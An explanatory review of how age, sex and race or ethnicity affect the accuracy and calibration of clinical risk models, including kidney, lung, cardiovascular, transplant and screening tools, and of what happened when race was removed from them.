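Hospital records contain a lot of information about age even when nobody enters it. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, examined a score that Scotland's health service calculates every month for about 80% of the population. People over 65 had much higher scores than people under 25. The difference shrank after the researchers adjusted for history of hospital visits and prescriptions, which suggests that much of it came from that history. However, in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025),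 a model without any demographic features ranked patients consistently worse than models that had them, though its errors were more evenly spread across groups. The comparison removed all demographic features at once, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was due to age.

AI models can work out a patient's age and sex from medical images. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) tested six models trained on images by erasing the parts of their internal representations that encoded age and sex. On eye photographs and chest X-rays, the AUC for detecting disease fell in all 12 settings. When ill patients were compared with healthy patients of the same age, the loss disappeared for one of the eye datasets and for fluid around the lungs. Matching patients by sex as well removed the remaining losses. The age and sex information had helped the models tell typical patients from atypical ones, but had not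 helped them see the disease. The paper calls this a shortcut. The information still reflects real differences in prevalence, which Bayes' rule would use, but a doctor who doesn't know that the score includes it may count the patient's age twice.

Age and sex account for more of a model's accuracy the further ahead it predicts. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained an AI system called Delphi-2M on the medical histories of about 400,000 British volunteers. It works like a language model but predicts a person's next diagnosis instead of the next word. The researchers gave it the histories of more than 63,000 other volunteers up to the age of 60 and had it simulate their later diagnoses. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for a forecast from age and sex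 alone. After twenty years, the figure was below 14%, so the medical histories added only one or two percentage points.

### When age decides who gets treated

When a risk model weights age heavily and the same threshold applies to everyone, many older people cross it whatever their readings, while younger people with very bad readings can stay below it. Krishnan and colleagues calculated how much PREVENT's ten-year estimate changes when one reading changes and the others stay average. For a 50-year-old woman, raising total cholesterol from 130 to 320 increases the estimated risk from 1.6% to 2.2%. A woman with average readings reaches 3% at age 57. At a systolic pressure of 200, the 50-year-old's estimated risk is 8.2%, about the same as that of a woman in her late sixties with average readings.

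*Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years*, an expert consensus statement, reports that the Pooled Cohort Equations place older people with favorable risk factors well above the risk levels at which doctors start discussing statins. Wald and colleagues found that a 20% threshold on the Framingham score would miss 52% of the people in their fifties who go on to have a heart attack or stroke, compared with 5% of those over 70.

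The predictions can still be accurate. A 50-year-old's ten-year risk is low, and treating older people prevents more disease in that time. Pencina and colleagues estimated that lowering systolic pressure below 130 would reduce ten-year risk by 1.1 percentage points at ages 45 to 54 and by 10.3 points at ages 75 to 84.

The argument against a single threshold is that a heart attack takes away more healthy years at 50 than at 70. In the simulation by Wald and colleagues, a first heart attack or stroke took away 21 years of life free of cardiovascular disease at 50 and 13 at 70. The threshold formula, p = C / (B + C), can account for this. Suppose that 7.5% is the right threshold at 70 and that the benefit B of preventing a heart attack is proportional to the years it saves. At 50, B is then 21/13 times as large, and the threshold falls to about 4.8%. More 50-year-olds with bad readings would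 then qualify, but one with average readings would still be far below the threshold. The formula doesn't settle the moral question of whether a year of life should count the same at every age.

### Age-specific thresholds and lifetime risk

One response is to set a lower threshold for younger people. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested this on a model that screens for cardiovascular disease using survey answers. With one threshold for everybody, sensitivity differed by up to 60 percentage points between age bands. Separate thresholds cut the gap to 7 points. Overall sensitivity stayed at 84%, so the model found more of the ill people in some age bands and fewer in others. Specificity fell from 68% to 56%, which means about 125 more false alarms for every 1,000 well people. The gap between age bands in the share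 of positives who were really ill grew from 2 points to 15, so the meaning of a positive result depended more on age.

Kaur and colleagues had more success with the heart failure model, whose F1-score improved substantially when they tailored its thresholds to age, sex and race. The F1-score combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. But it doesn't count the well people whom a model correctly classifies as negative, so a better F1 doesn't show that patients would be better off.

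The other response is to predict further ahead. PREVENT gives 30-year estimates for people aged 30 to 59. Krishnan and colleagues calculated that a 30-year-old woman with average readings has a ten-year risk of 0.3% and a 30-year risk of 2.5%. For a 59-year-old woman, the 30-year risk is 20.5%. The longer horizon gives young people a risk large enough to discuss, but 30-year risk still rises about eightfold between 30 and 59, so a single threshold would also favor older people. To find the young people who most need attention, a doctor would have to compare them with others their age. The benefit of treatment is also harder to estimate over 30 years, since no trial has kept people on statins or blood pressure drugs that long.

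### Sex

Sex usually adds less accuracy than age, but the difference depends on the disease, and sex matters a lot for coronary disease in middle age. *Polygenic risk score improves the accuracy of a clinical risk score* reports on 272,307 British volunteers. Men made up 46% of the volunteers and 72% of those who developed the disease, so sex alone would give an AUC of 0.64. The Pooled Cohort Equations had a C-statistic of 0.66 among the men and 0.71 among the women, but 0.72 in everyone together, because the combined figure also reflects the ranking of men above women. In the Chilean model of high blood pressure, by contrast, age moved the average prediction about seven times as much as sex did.

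Recording only a patient's sex also leaves out differences in risk among women. In *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model*, Wambua, Crowe and colleagues (2025) tested QRISK3, a British heart risk score with a separate equation for women, on 567,667 women aged 15 to 49 who had been pregnant. Adding pregnancy complications and related conditions, such as pre-eclampsia and stillbirth, raised the C-statistic from 0.703 to 0.726.

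Of two widely used scores, one recently added sex and the other removed it. MELD, which added it, ranks patients waiting for a liver transplant in the United States by their risk of dying within 90 days. The previous version used blood measurements of bilirubin, clotting time, sodium and creatinine. Women tend to have less muscle than men and therefore make less creatinine, so a woman with failing kidneys got fewer points than a man whose kidneys were equally bad, and she waited longer. W. Ray Kim and colleagues refitted the score in 2021 on everyone who joined the American waiting list from 2016 to 2018. The new version, MELD 3.0, gives women an extra 1.33 points. In a patient with normal albumin (a blood protein that the new score also counts), this is the same as raising the creatinine reading by about 13%.

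MELD 3.0 raised the C-statistic for death within 90 days from 0.862 to 0.869, and the new sex term was only one of several changes behind that small gain. The effect on patients' priority was clearer. Among patients who died, a net 8.8% moved into a higher priority tier, and women benefited most. In a simulation of the whole allocation system, deaths on the waiting list fell from 7,850 to 7,788. The American transplant network adopted MELD 3.0 in July 2023. Like the old race adjustment for kidney function, the sex term corrects for muscle only on average, so it does not help a frail man with little muscle. It also does not address another reason women wait longer, which is that many donor livers are too big for them.

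The second score, CHA2DS2-VASc, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and being 65 to 74, and two points each for an earlier stroke and being 75 or older. It also gave one point for being female, because women in older studies had more strokes. Doctors use the total to decide who should take anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding.

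The point for women had stopped affecting most decisions before the European Society of Cardiology removed it in 2024. The 2020 European guideline recommended anticoagulants from two points for men and from three for women, so the higher threshold canceled the extra point. In 2024 the society renamed the score CHA2DS2-VA and set a threshold of two for everyone. Its reasons were that the sex point made the score more complicated for doctors and patients, and that it left out people who are non-binary, transgender or taking sex hormones.

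Konsta Teppo and colleagues used Finland's national registry of atrial fibrillation to compare the stroke risk score with and without sex in patients who were not taking anticoagulants. In 2007 and 2008, the version with sex predicted strokes better. By 2017 and 2018, women's extra risk had faded and the two versions did about equally well. The 2023 American guideline kept both the sex point and the separate thresholds for men and women, so a woman with atrial fibrillation would usually get the same recommendation in the United States as in Europe.

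## How much accuracy do race and ethnicity add?

Adding race to a risk model usually changes its AUC by less than 0.01, but it can greatly change the risk that the model predicts for a whole group. Suppose that 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B have the same values for every other predictor, and that 40 people in group A and 80 in group B will fall ill. A model that omits group gives all 2,000 people a risk of 6%. Its calibration looks perfect overall, because 120 of the 2,000 fall ill, but it predicts 60 cases in each group, 1.5 times the true number in group A and 0.75 times in group B. If doctors treat people whose predicted risk is at least 7.5%, they will treat nobody, although everyone in group B has a risk of 8%. A model that includes group predicts 4% for group A and 8% for group B, so doctors would treat group B.

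In real data, readings vary within each group, and a model can rank people about as well without a group term as with one. The AUC measures only ranking, so it misses the error shown by the ratio of expected to observed cases (1.5 and 0.75 here).

### Breast cancer: a small change in AUC and a large one in calibration

In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed race and ethnicity from a model that helps American women decide how often to have a mammogram and whether to have extra imaging. The other inputs are age, family history, earlier biopsies, body mass index and breast density. The data covered 3.3 million screening mammograms from 931,186 women aged 40 to 74, who developed 1,870 advanced cancers before their next screening was due.

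The overall AUC was 0.682 with race and ethnicity and 0.677 without them. The table gives the results by group. The last column covers women screened every year.

| Group | AUC with race | AUC without race | Expected / observed cancers without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.658 | 0.664 | 1.28 |
| Black | 0.653 | 0.656 | 0.61 |
| Hispanic | 0.666 | 0.663 | 0.97 |
| White | 0.684 | 0.682 | 1.08 |
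| Other or multiple | 0.679 | 0.695 | 0.82 |

Without race, the model predicted only 61% of the advanced cancers that Black women developed. This shortfall barely affected the overall AUC because Black women had only 9% of the yearly mammograms, so about three-quarters of the pairs compared to calculate such an AUC would include no Black woman.

With race in the model, the ratio of predicted to observed cases was 1.00 in every group. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because a logistic regression with a term for each group forces the two totals to match in the data used to fit it. Kerlikowske and colleagues describe cross-validation, which tests a model on people left out of the fitting, only for the AUC. The shortfall for Black women without race is firmer evidence. The ratio's uncertainty interval runs from 0.53 to 0.70, and the ratio was also low, at 0.74, in women screened every two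 years.

The model with race classified 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer despite yearly screening as intermediate or high risk, compared with 47.5% for the model without race. It also classified 58.5% of all Black women that way, compared with 24.1%, and very few of the additional women would ever develop the disease. Including race had the opposite effect for Asian women, whose risk the model without race overestimated. Among those who developed advanced cancer, the share in these categories fell from 16.7% to 6.1%.

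### Comparisons that can't detect a difference

A study of one population can't show how much race adds to accuracy. The International IgA Nephropathy Prediction Tool, which predicts the course of an immune disease of the kidney, comes in versions with and without race. Phongphithakchai, Thongrueang and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of the international IgA nephropathy prediction tool*, tested both versions on 133 patients at a hospital in southern Thailand. The C-statistic was 0.753 with race and 0.754 without it. If all the patients belong to one racial category, the race term can't change anyone's rank, so the difference must come from different weights on the other inputs.

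The race term could still make all the predictions too high or too low. The study's calibration slope would not detect this, because it measures whether predictions are spread out as widely as real risks, and adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The slopes were 1.05 and 1.01, with uncertainty intervals from about 0.5 to 1.7. The tool seems to rank Thai patients fairly well, but these results are almost no help in judging what race would add in a clinic with a mixed population.

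The C-statistic also changes little when a term affects only a small group. Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, dropped Hispanic ethnicity and sex from their model, partly because the C-statistic stayed at 0.73 without them. But only 295 of the 6,940 patients were Hispanic, so the C-statistic would have barely moved even if their risk had been very different. If the odds ratio of 0.75 for Hispanic patients is accurate, a model without the term would give a risk of about 30% for a Hispanic patient whose real risk is 24%. The uncertainty interval, 0.54 to 1.05, includes 1, so there may be no difference. The researchers checked calibration separately for Black and White patients but not for Hispanic patients.

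Adding race still barely changes the overall AUC in larger and more varied data. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, for instance, reports an AUC of 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it.

### Colorectal cancer that returns after surgery

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, 2023) studied 4,230 patients in the Kaiser Permanente Southern California health system who had surgery for colorectal cancer. Within three years the cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian patients (including Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders), 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

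Adding race to the model, and letting its effect vary with the stage of the cancer, left the overall AUC at 0.75 but improved the calibration slope for Black patients from 1.51 to 1.09. A slope of 1.51 means that the predictions were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones.

Doctors must decide who needs frequent follow-up tests, and the researchers used a risk threshold of 5%. The model without race missed 3.1% of recurrences among White patients, 10.0% among Asian patients and 12.0% among Hispanic patients. Adding race changed these rates to 7.9%, 1.6% and 9.2%, respectively. It also raised the share of Asian patients flagged unnecessarily from 64.4% to 81.9%. Only about 60 Asian patients had a recurrence, so the drop from 10.0% to 1.6% represents about five people.

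Khor and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that including race improved predictions for minority patients and made the model fairer. Including race improved calibration for Black patients and reduced missed recurrences for the minority groups. But no group's AUC rose, and overall net benefit fell slightly. The gap in AUC between the best and worst groups shrank from 0.073 to 0.047, mainly because the AUC for Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.76.

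Letting race change the weight of every input made predictions worse. Two further models did this, one through interaction terms and the other by fitting a separate model to each group. Both had an overall AUC of 0.73, and the AUC for Asian patients fell from 0.72 to 0.68. There were only 490 Asian patients, probably too few to estimate a full set of weights reliably.

### Stroke: a gap that race can't close

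Some models rank Black patients less accurately than White patients, and adding a race term can't fix that. In *Predictive Accuracy of Stroke Risk Prediction Models Across Black and White Race*, Hong, Pencina and colleagues (2023) tested three published models and two new machine-learning ones on 62,482 Black and White Americans aged 45 or older who had never had a stroke. The three published models had overall C-statistics of 0.72 or 0.73 for predicting stroke over the next ten years. All three scored 0.76 among White women and 0.69 among Black women. Among men, they scored 0.71 to 0.72 for White participants and 0.64 to 0.66 for Black participants.

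One of the three, the Pooled Cohort Equations, had the gap even though it has separate versions for Black and White adults. The machine-learning models did no better. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models need more risk factors. Part of the gap could also come from a narrower range of ages or risks among the Black participants.

*Exploring trade-offs in equitable stroke risk prediction* (Engelhard, Wojdyla and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested two proposed remedies. One was to remove race from the model, and the other was to add a parity constraint, which pushes predictions for Black and White people closer together during training. The constraint improved ranking between people of different races but made calibration worse within each race. The race-free models fell in between. Engelhard and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a model according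 to the benefits and harms of its intended use.

A higher AUC in a minority group doesn't necessarily mean that a model works better for that group. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) examined a score that predicts in-hospital death among intensive care patients. The score's AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for White patients, but the score was badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for White patients. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* reports an AUC of 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients in a model that predicts persistent opioid use. The paper connects such results to upstream bias, which enters before anyone builds the model. If the bias is in the label, a high AUC may partly measure how well the model predicts what doctors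 record.

### Diabetes screening

A screening rule is a simple risk model. In 2021 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended diabetes testing for adults aged 35 to 70 with a BMI of 25 or more. In *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States*, Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues (2022) used a national health survey of 19,335 adults to estimate how common diabetes was at the rule's lower limits, age 35 and a BMI of 25. The estimates were 1.4% for White Americans, 3.0% for Hispanic Americans, 3.5% for Black Americans and 3.8% for Asian Americans.

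They then looked for the BMI at which 35-year-olds in each minority group reached the White figure of 1.4%. It was 20 for Asian Americans, 18.5 for Hispanic Americans and below 18.5, the underweight cutoff, for Black Americans. The uncertainty ranges all run from below 18.5 to 23 or 24, so they are entirely below 25 but overlap too much to rank the three groups. ACP's *Tailoring diabetes screening by race, ethnicity may lead to earlier diagnosis* (2022) gives the equivalent starting ages for people with a BMI of 25 or more: 21 for Black, 23 for Asian and 25 for Hispanic Americans.

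Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, used the same survey to fit a model with only age and BMI. About 2% of Asian Americans with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, as did just under 1.5% of White Americans with a predicted risk of 2%. Adding ten more inputs, including waist size, family history, income and health insurance, did not remove the miscalibration, but adding race and ethnicity largely did. Most people would still get the same screening recommendation with or without race and ethnicity in the model.

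A rule without race can also miss fewer cases in every group by testing more people. *Detecting Dysglycemia Using the 2015 United States Preventive Services Task Force* reports that the Task Force's 2015 criteria, which started at age 40, caught 54.5% of White patients and 37.7% of Hispanic patients who developed diabetes or prediabetes at a group of community health centers. More of the Hispanic patients were under 40 or of normal weight. *Clinical performance and health equity implications* found that the American Diabetes Association's 2023 criteria, which cover everyone from age 35 and some younger people, caught 95.0% of cases, with no overall difference by race, though differences remained among men. But those criteria made 83.1% of adults eligible for testing, including nearly three-quarters of those with normal blood sugar.

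Heart disease models without race can also be miscalibrated for Asian Americans. In *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested the race-free PREVENT equations on the records of 554,675 adults and found consistent calibration in most groups. But at the 95th percentile of predicted risk, 10.3% of White patients had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, compared with 6.6% of Asian patients.

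Neighborhood data may be able to replace race in some models. *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* compared a model that used race with one that used neighborhood indicators, and the AUCs were mostly similar, between 0.54 and 0.62. But researchers choose how many ill and healthy people to include in a case-control study, so the study on its own can't show whether the predicted percentages are right.

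### A race term in a new place or a later year

When Shah and colleagues applied lung equations fitted to British data to American data, race, like immigration status, worked poorly for some groups. Adding race to an equation with height cut the average error for Asian adults by 48.3% in Britain but raised it by 1.8% in the United States. The British categories did not include Hispanic adults, so the researchers classed them as "Other", and adding race raised their average error by 22.1%. A likely reason for the result among Asian adults is that "Asian" covers different people in the two countries. Most British people recorded as Asian have South Asian ancestry, while the American category includes large Chinese, Filipino, Indian and Vietnamese populations.

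There is weaker evidence that a race term can go out of date. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) tested several heart transplant models on patients from a later period. IMPACT was the only model that used race and sex as inputs, and the only one whose average predictions fitted some racial groups better than others (p = 0.002). But the researchers ran 112 tests, and only three gave p < 0.05, fewer than the five or six expected by chance alone.

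### Differences within a category

A model that uses a single term for a broad racial or ethnic category misses differences in risk within that category. ACP reports that among normal-weight Americans aged 35 to 70, 12.2% of Mexican Americans and 7.0% of other Hispanic Americans had diabetes, compared with 3.5% of White Americans. A model with one Hispanic term would give both Hispanic groups the same estimate, somewhere between their two rates, which would be too low for Mexican Americans and too high for the others. That estimate would still be closer to each group's rate than the White rate is.

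The Asian category also combines groups with different risks. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* compared about 90,000 Chinese, Filipino and South Asian adults with 283,110 White adults in the same California health plan. Diabetes was more common in the Asian groups than in White adults at every weight level, and most common among Filipino and South Asian adults.

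Researchers often combine racial and ethnic groups because the samples are too small to analyze each one separately. Aggarwal and colleagues had too few participants to study differences within their categories. The breast cancer model puts Pacific Islander women, who have a raised risk of advanced disease, in a category with Native American women and women of two or more races. Khor and colleagues excluded multiracial patients.

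### Whose race is in the record

Hospitals' records of race often disagree with what patients report. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* describes clerks who assigned a race from a patient's surname or appearance, and cites a survey at two New York clinics in which 33% and 22% of respondents identified differently from their records. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared records with the answers of 4,333 parents. Even with the loosest of three matching methods, the recorded race was wrong for as many as one child in five in one health system and one in nine in the other two. People with several backgrounds are especially hard to record. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* reports that 26.8% of 561 children surveyed at a Kansas City hospital had two or more races or ethnicities,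 but the hospital's records showed this for only 11.6%.

Such errors weaken a race term. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study in which health records correctly identified 70.9% of patients who described themselves as Black and 98.8% of those who did not. Suppose that records identify group B in the opening example equally well, and that the errors are unrelated to health. Of the 1,000 people in group B, 291 are recorded as group A, and 12 people from group A are recorded as group B. The average risk is then 7.9% among people recorded as group B and 4.9% among those recorded as group A. The odds ratio between the groups falls from 2.1 to 1.7, so a study based on these records would underestimate the difference. A model fitted to them would put the 709 correctly recorded people in group B above the 7.5% threshold, but it would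 give the other 291 a risk of 4.9% when their true risk is 8%.

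## What happened when race was taken out of clinical tools, and what replaced it?

When a laboratory drops the race term from a formula, some patients' results change even though their health has not. Following those patients shows what effect the term had and who gains or loses without it.

Most clinical tools that use race have not changed. A study reported in For The Record, a magazine about medical records, found 48 clinical calculators with race as a predictor, and developers had revised seven of them. Those seven cover kidney function, the quality of donated kidneys, lung function, heart disease, vaginal birth after a cesarean, anemia in pregnancy and urinary infections in children. According to The Markup's *Is the Patient Black?* (2025), 42 risk calculators, 15 medications and five medical devices still used race or ethnicity in March 2025. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical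 Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a review by the health policy research group KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from such tools.

Developers have removed race in different ways. UTICalc, the calculator for feverish children, now uses earlier urinary infections and how long the fever has lasted instead. The developers of the main kidney equation didn't replace race with anything, but refitted the other weights so that the errors fall more evenly across racial groups.

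### Kidney function: the 2021 equation

The race term in kidney equations shrank over the years. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by 21% in the first widely used equation, 16% in its successor and 8% in a version that also used cystatin C. The first hospitals to abandon the term left the rest of the equation unchanged. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology instead recommended a refitted equation developed by Lesley Inker and colleagues. Inker's group compared the options with directly measured kidney function, and the table gives the median error in eGFR points.

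| Equation using creatinine | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old equation with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Old equation, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The 2021 equation therefore halves the error that deletion caused for Black patients and pays for it with a larger error for everyone else. Whether that matters depends on how close a patient is to a threshold. In the United States, a patient with failing kidneys starts to collect transplant waiting time when eGFR falls to 20, or when dialysis begins. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, the two equations are

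old: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age (× 1.159 if Black)

new: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail. Under the old equation, a 50-year-old Black man reached an eGFR of 20 at a creatinine of about 3.8, while other men of that age reached it at about 3.4. Under the new equation, all 50-year-old men reach it at about 3.6, so Black men now qualify earlier than they did and other men slightly later.

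A lower eGFR brings patients earlier referral and transplant listing, but it also leads doctors to reduce or withhold some drugs and to turn away would-be kidney donors. An estimate that is too low can leave a Black patient undertreated, while one that is too high can lead to an overdose in another patient. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organizations nevertheless want race-free eGFR used for medication decisions nationwide. McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly.

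Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine avoids much of this trade-off. Hsu and colleagues found that cystatin C levels hardly differ between Black and other patients with the same kidney function. Inker and colleagues showed that a race-free equation using both substances was more accurate than one using creatinine alone, and had smaller differences between racial groups. It also barely changed the estimated number of Black Americans with chronic kidney disease, whereas the new creatinine equation increased it. However, cystatin C costs more to measure, many laboratories don't test for it routinely, and smoking, obesity, inflammation and steroid drugs all affect its level.

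In 2022 Elaine Ku and colleagues tested how the race-free creatinine and cystatin C equations affect the time between reaching an eGFR of 20 and kidney failure. A patient could spend this time on the transplant waiting list before needing dialysis. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* (2022) reports that without race adjustment Black patients would get about as much of this time as White patients.

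A patient could gain that time only if someone makes the referral. Marika Cusick and colleagues compared referrals and visits to kidney specialists in Stanford's health system before and after it switched to the 2021 equation, and found no significant change in either. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms*, a policy brief on this work, concludes that technical fixes alone can't remove such deep inequities. This is one health system with good access to specialists, so it may not be typical, but the result suggests that a corrected estimate may not change what doctors do.

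### Giving back transplant waiting time

The new equation did not restore waiting time to people whose transplant listing the old one had already delayed. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based eGFR from listing decisions in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required every kidney program to search old records and backdate waiting time for eligible candidates. This remedy still uses race, since candidates qualify if they are registered as Black in the system and have a documented eGFR above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race term (OPTN, 2025).

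Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after this policy, using national data from January 2022 to June 2025. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports that 21,119 candidates received credit totaling 51,061 years. The median credit was 1.7 years and the mean about 2.4, so some people gained far more than others. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then leveled off, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). By the end of the study, 7,484 of the candidates with credit had received a kidney.

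Priority on a waiting list is relative, so moving some people up moves others down. The transplant rate for other candidates did not change significantly, but the study could have missed a small drop. This makes the result weaker evidence that the policy did not harm them than L. Ebony Boulware suggested in a commentary on the study. Black patients made up 31% of the candidates. If the number of kidneys had stayed fixed, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 in their transplant rate would have lowered the others' rate by about 2.4 per 1,000. The overall transplant rate was also rising during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Some other candidates probably waited a little longer, but this doesn't make the policy unfair, since the credit restores time that patients would have had under a formula without race.

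Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any waiting-time credit. Some had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test result that the race term could have distorted. Others had been tested but couldn't provide the results. At Northwestern's transplant center in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black candidates whom the national system had flagged for review. Of these, 109 received credit, with a median of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21. Another 104 had no qualifying laboratory results that the center could access. The remaining 61 received a transplant, left the list or died before the center reviewed them.

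Old results are often scattered among emergency departments, family doctors and commercial laboratories. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a study by Jesse Schold, who found that the share of candidates with credit varied between centers. Schold suggests that patients with better access to care probably also had better access to old results. If so, the remedy worked least well for the people with the least care. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, a summary from Khazanchi's institution, adds that longer-term outcomes still need study. The figures so far count transplants but not how long people live.

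### Lung function: impaired on paper

Until recently, a lung test used a lower expected value for Black patients than for White patients. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of expected values, called GLI Global, which averages data from several populations with equal weight. The new value falls between the old ones, so the same test result now looks worse for a Black patient and better for a White patient.

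Suppose the old expected volume was 4.0 liters for a White man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, and the new one is 3.7 for both. Each man blows out 2.9 liters. The Black man's result falls from 85% of the expected volume to 78%, and the White man's rises from 73% to 78%. With a cutoff of 80%, the Black man now counts as having a lung impairment, and the White man's impairment counts as milder than before.

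In 2024, James Diao and colleagues estimated the national effect of switching from race-based to race-neutral lung-function reference values by applying both to data on 369,077 people. The switch would change the diagnosis or severity of lung impairment for 12.5 million Americans. Impairment without blocked airways would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among White people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans.

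Lung test results can also affect whether someone gets a job or an operation. Diao and colleagues estimated that switching to race-neutral equations would change 2.28 million people's eligibility for occupations with lung requirements, such as firefighting. Black applicants would fail more often and White applicants less often. Surgeons also use the test to judge whether a patient with lung cancer can manage with part of a lung removed. Sidra Bonner and colleagues gave surgeons a written case of a patient with early lung cancer and varied only how the lung results had been calculated. When the results were adjusted for Black patients, 79% of surgeons recommended removing a whole lobe, the standard operation, compared with 53% when the results were race-neutral. The race-neutral results would spare some patients a dangerous operation if they are closer to the truth, but would deny some the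 treatment most likely to cure them if they are too pessimistic.

Nobody has shown which set of values is right. Diao and colleagues compared how well the two sets predicted symptoms, hospital use, new disease and death, and the C-statistics differed by −0.008 to 0.011. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* lists the harms of adjusting for race, which may miss disease in Black and Asian patients and make it harder for them to get treatment and disability benefits. The harms on both sides are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from recalculating old tests. No study has followed patients whose classification changed to find out whether they did better.

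Hospitals have been slow to drop race adjustment. The NYC Health Department ran a coalition to end it, and the coalition let each institution choose which tools to work on. Eight chose lung tests, and according to the Digital Medicine Society, five of them were still planning the change in 2024.

### Vaginal birth after a cesarean

When the old calculator gave a White woman a 60% chance of a successful vaginal birth, it gave a Black woman with identical answers 43% because of its race term. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists says that women with a chance of at least 60% to 70% have no more complications if they try labor than if they have a planned cesarean. A doctor who relied on the calculator could therefore have advised the White woman to try labor and the Black woman to plan a cesarean.

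In 2021, William Grobman and colleagues published a version of their calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean that leaves out race and ethnicity. It adds an input for chronic high blood pressure that needs treatment. AAFP's *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools* reports that the new version has excellent calibration and about the same AUC as the old one.

Both are overall figures, and Coots and colleagues point out that the developers did not report accuracy by race or ethnicity. They also cite evidence that Black and Hispanic women succeed less often than White women. If so, a calculator without race would probably overestimate the chance of success for Black and Hispanic women and underestimate it for White women. An overestimate can lead to a labor that ends in an unplanned cesarean, which is riskier than a planned one, and an underestimate can lead to an operation the woman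 didn't need.

But a birth counts as a success only if the doctor doesn't decide on surgery during labor. If doctors give up on labor sooner with Black women, the lower success rate partly reflects those decisions, and a calculator that predicts it accurately builds them into the next patient's estimate.

The calculator may have had less influence than one would expect from the debate over it. According to the Digital Medicine Society, New York hospitals that chose to work on it reported that their doctors hardly used it. Race still affected how doctors counseled women about labor, and removing it from the online calculator would not change that, so the coalition turned to improving those conversations instead.

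### Heart disease: race went, and so did much else

The Pooled Cohort Equations had separate versions for Black and White patients. In an example their developers published, the ten-year risk for a 55-year-old with healthy readings was 3.0% for a Black woman and 2.1% for a White woman, and 6.1% for a Black man and 5.3% for a White man. PREVENT doesn't use race, so the two women get the same figure, as do the two men. But PREVENT also uses newer data, adds kidney function, and offers two laboratory tests and the neighborhood deprivation score as optional inputs. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of removing race.

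Most early concern about PREVENT was that it lowered risk estimates, whatever the cause. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* compared it with the older tool in 50,123 patients at Vanderbilt's primary care clinics. The average ten-year risk fell from 7.5% to 3.6%. Among patients not yet taking statins, eligibility fell by 78.2% overall and by 82.6% for women. In 2024, James Diao and colleagues projected that using PREVENT with the existing treatment thresholds would remove 14.3 million Americans from the group receiving or eligible for statins, which could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. The change would affect a larger share of Black adults than of White adults.

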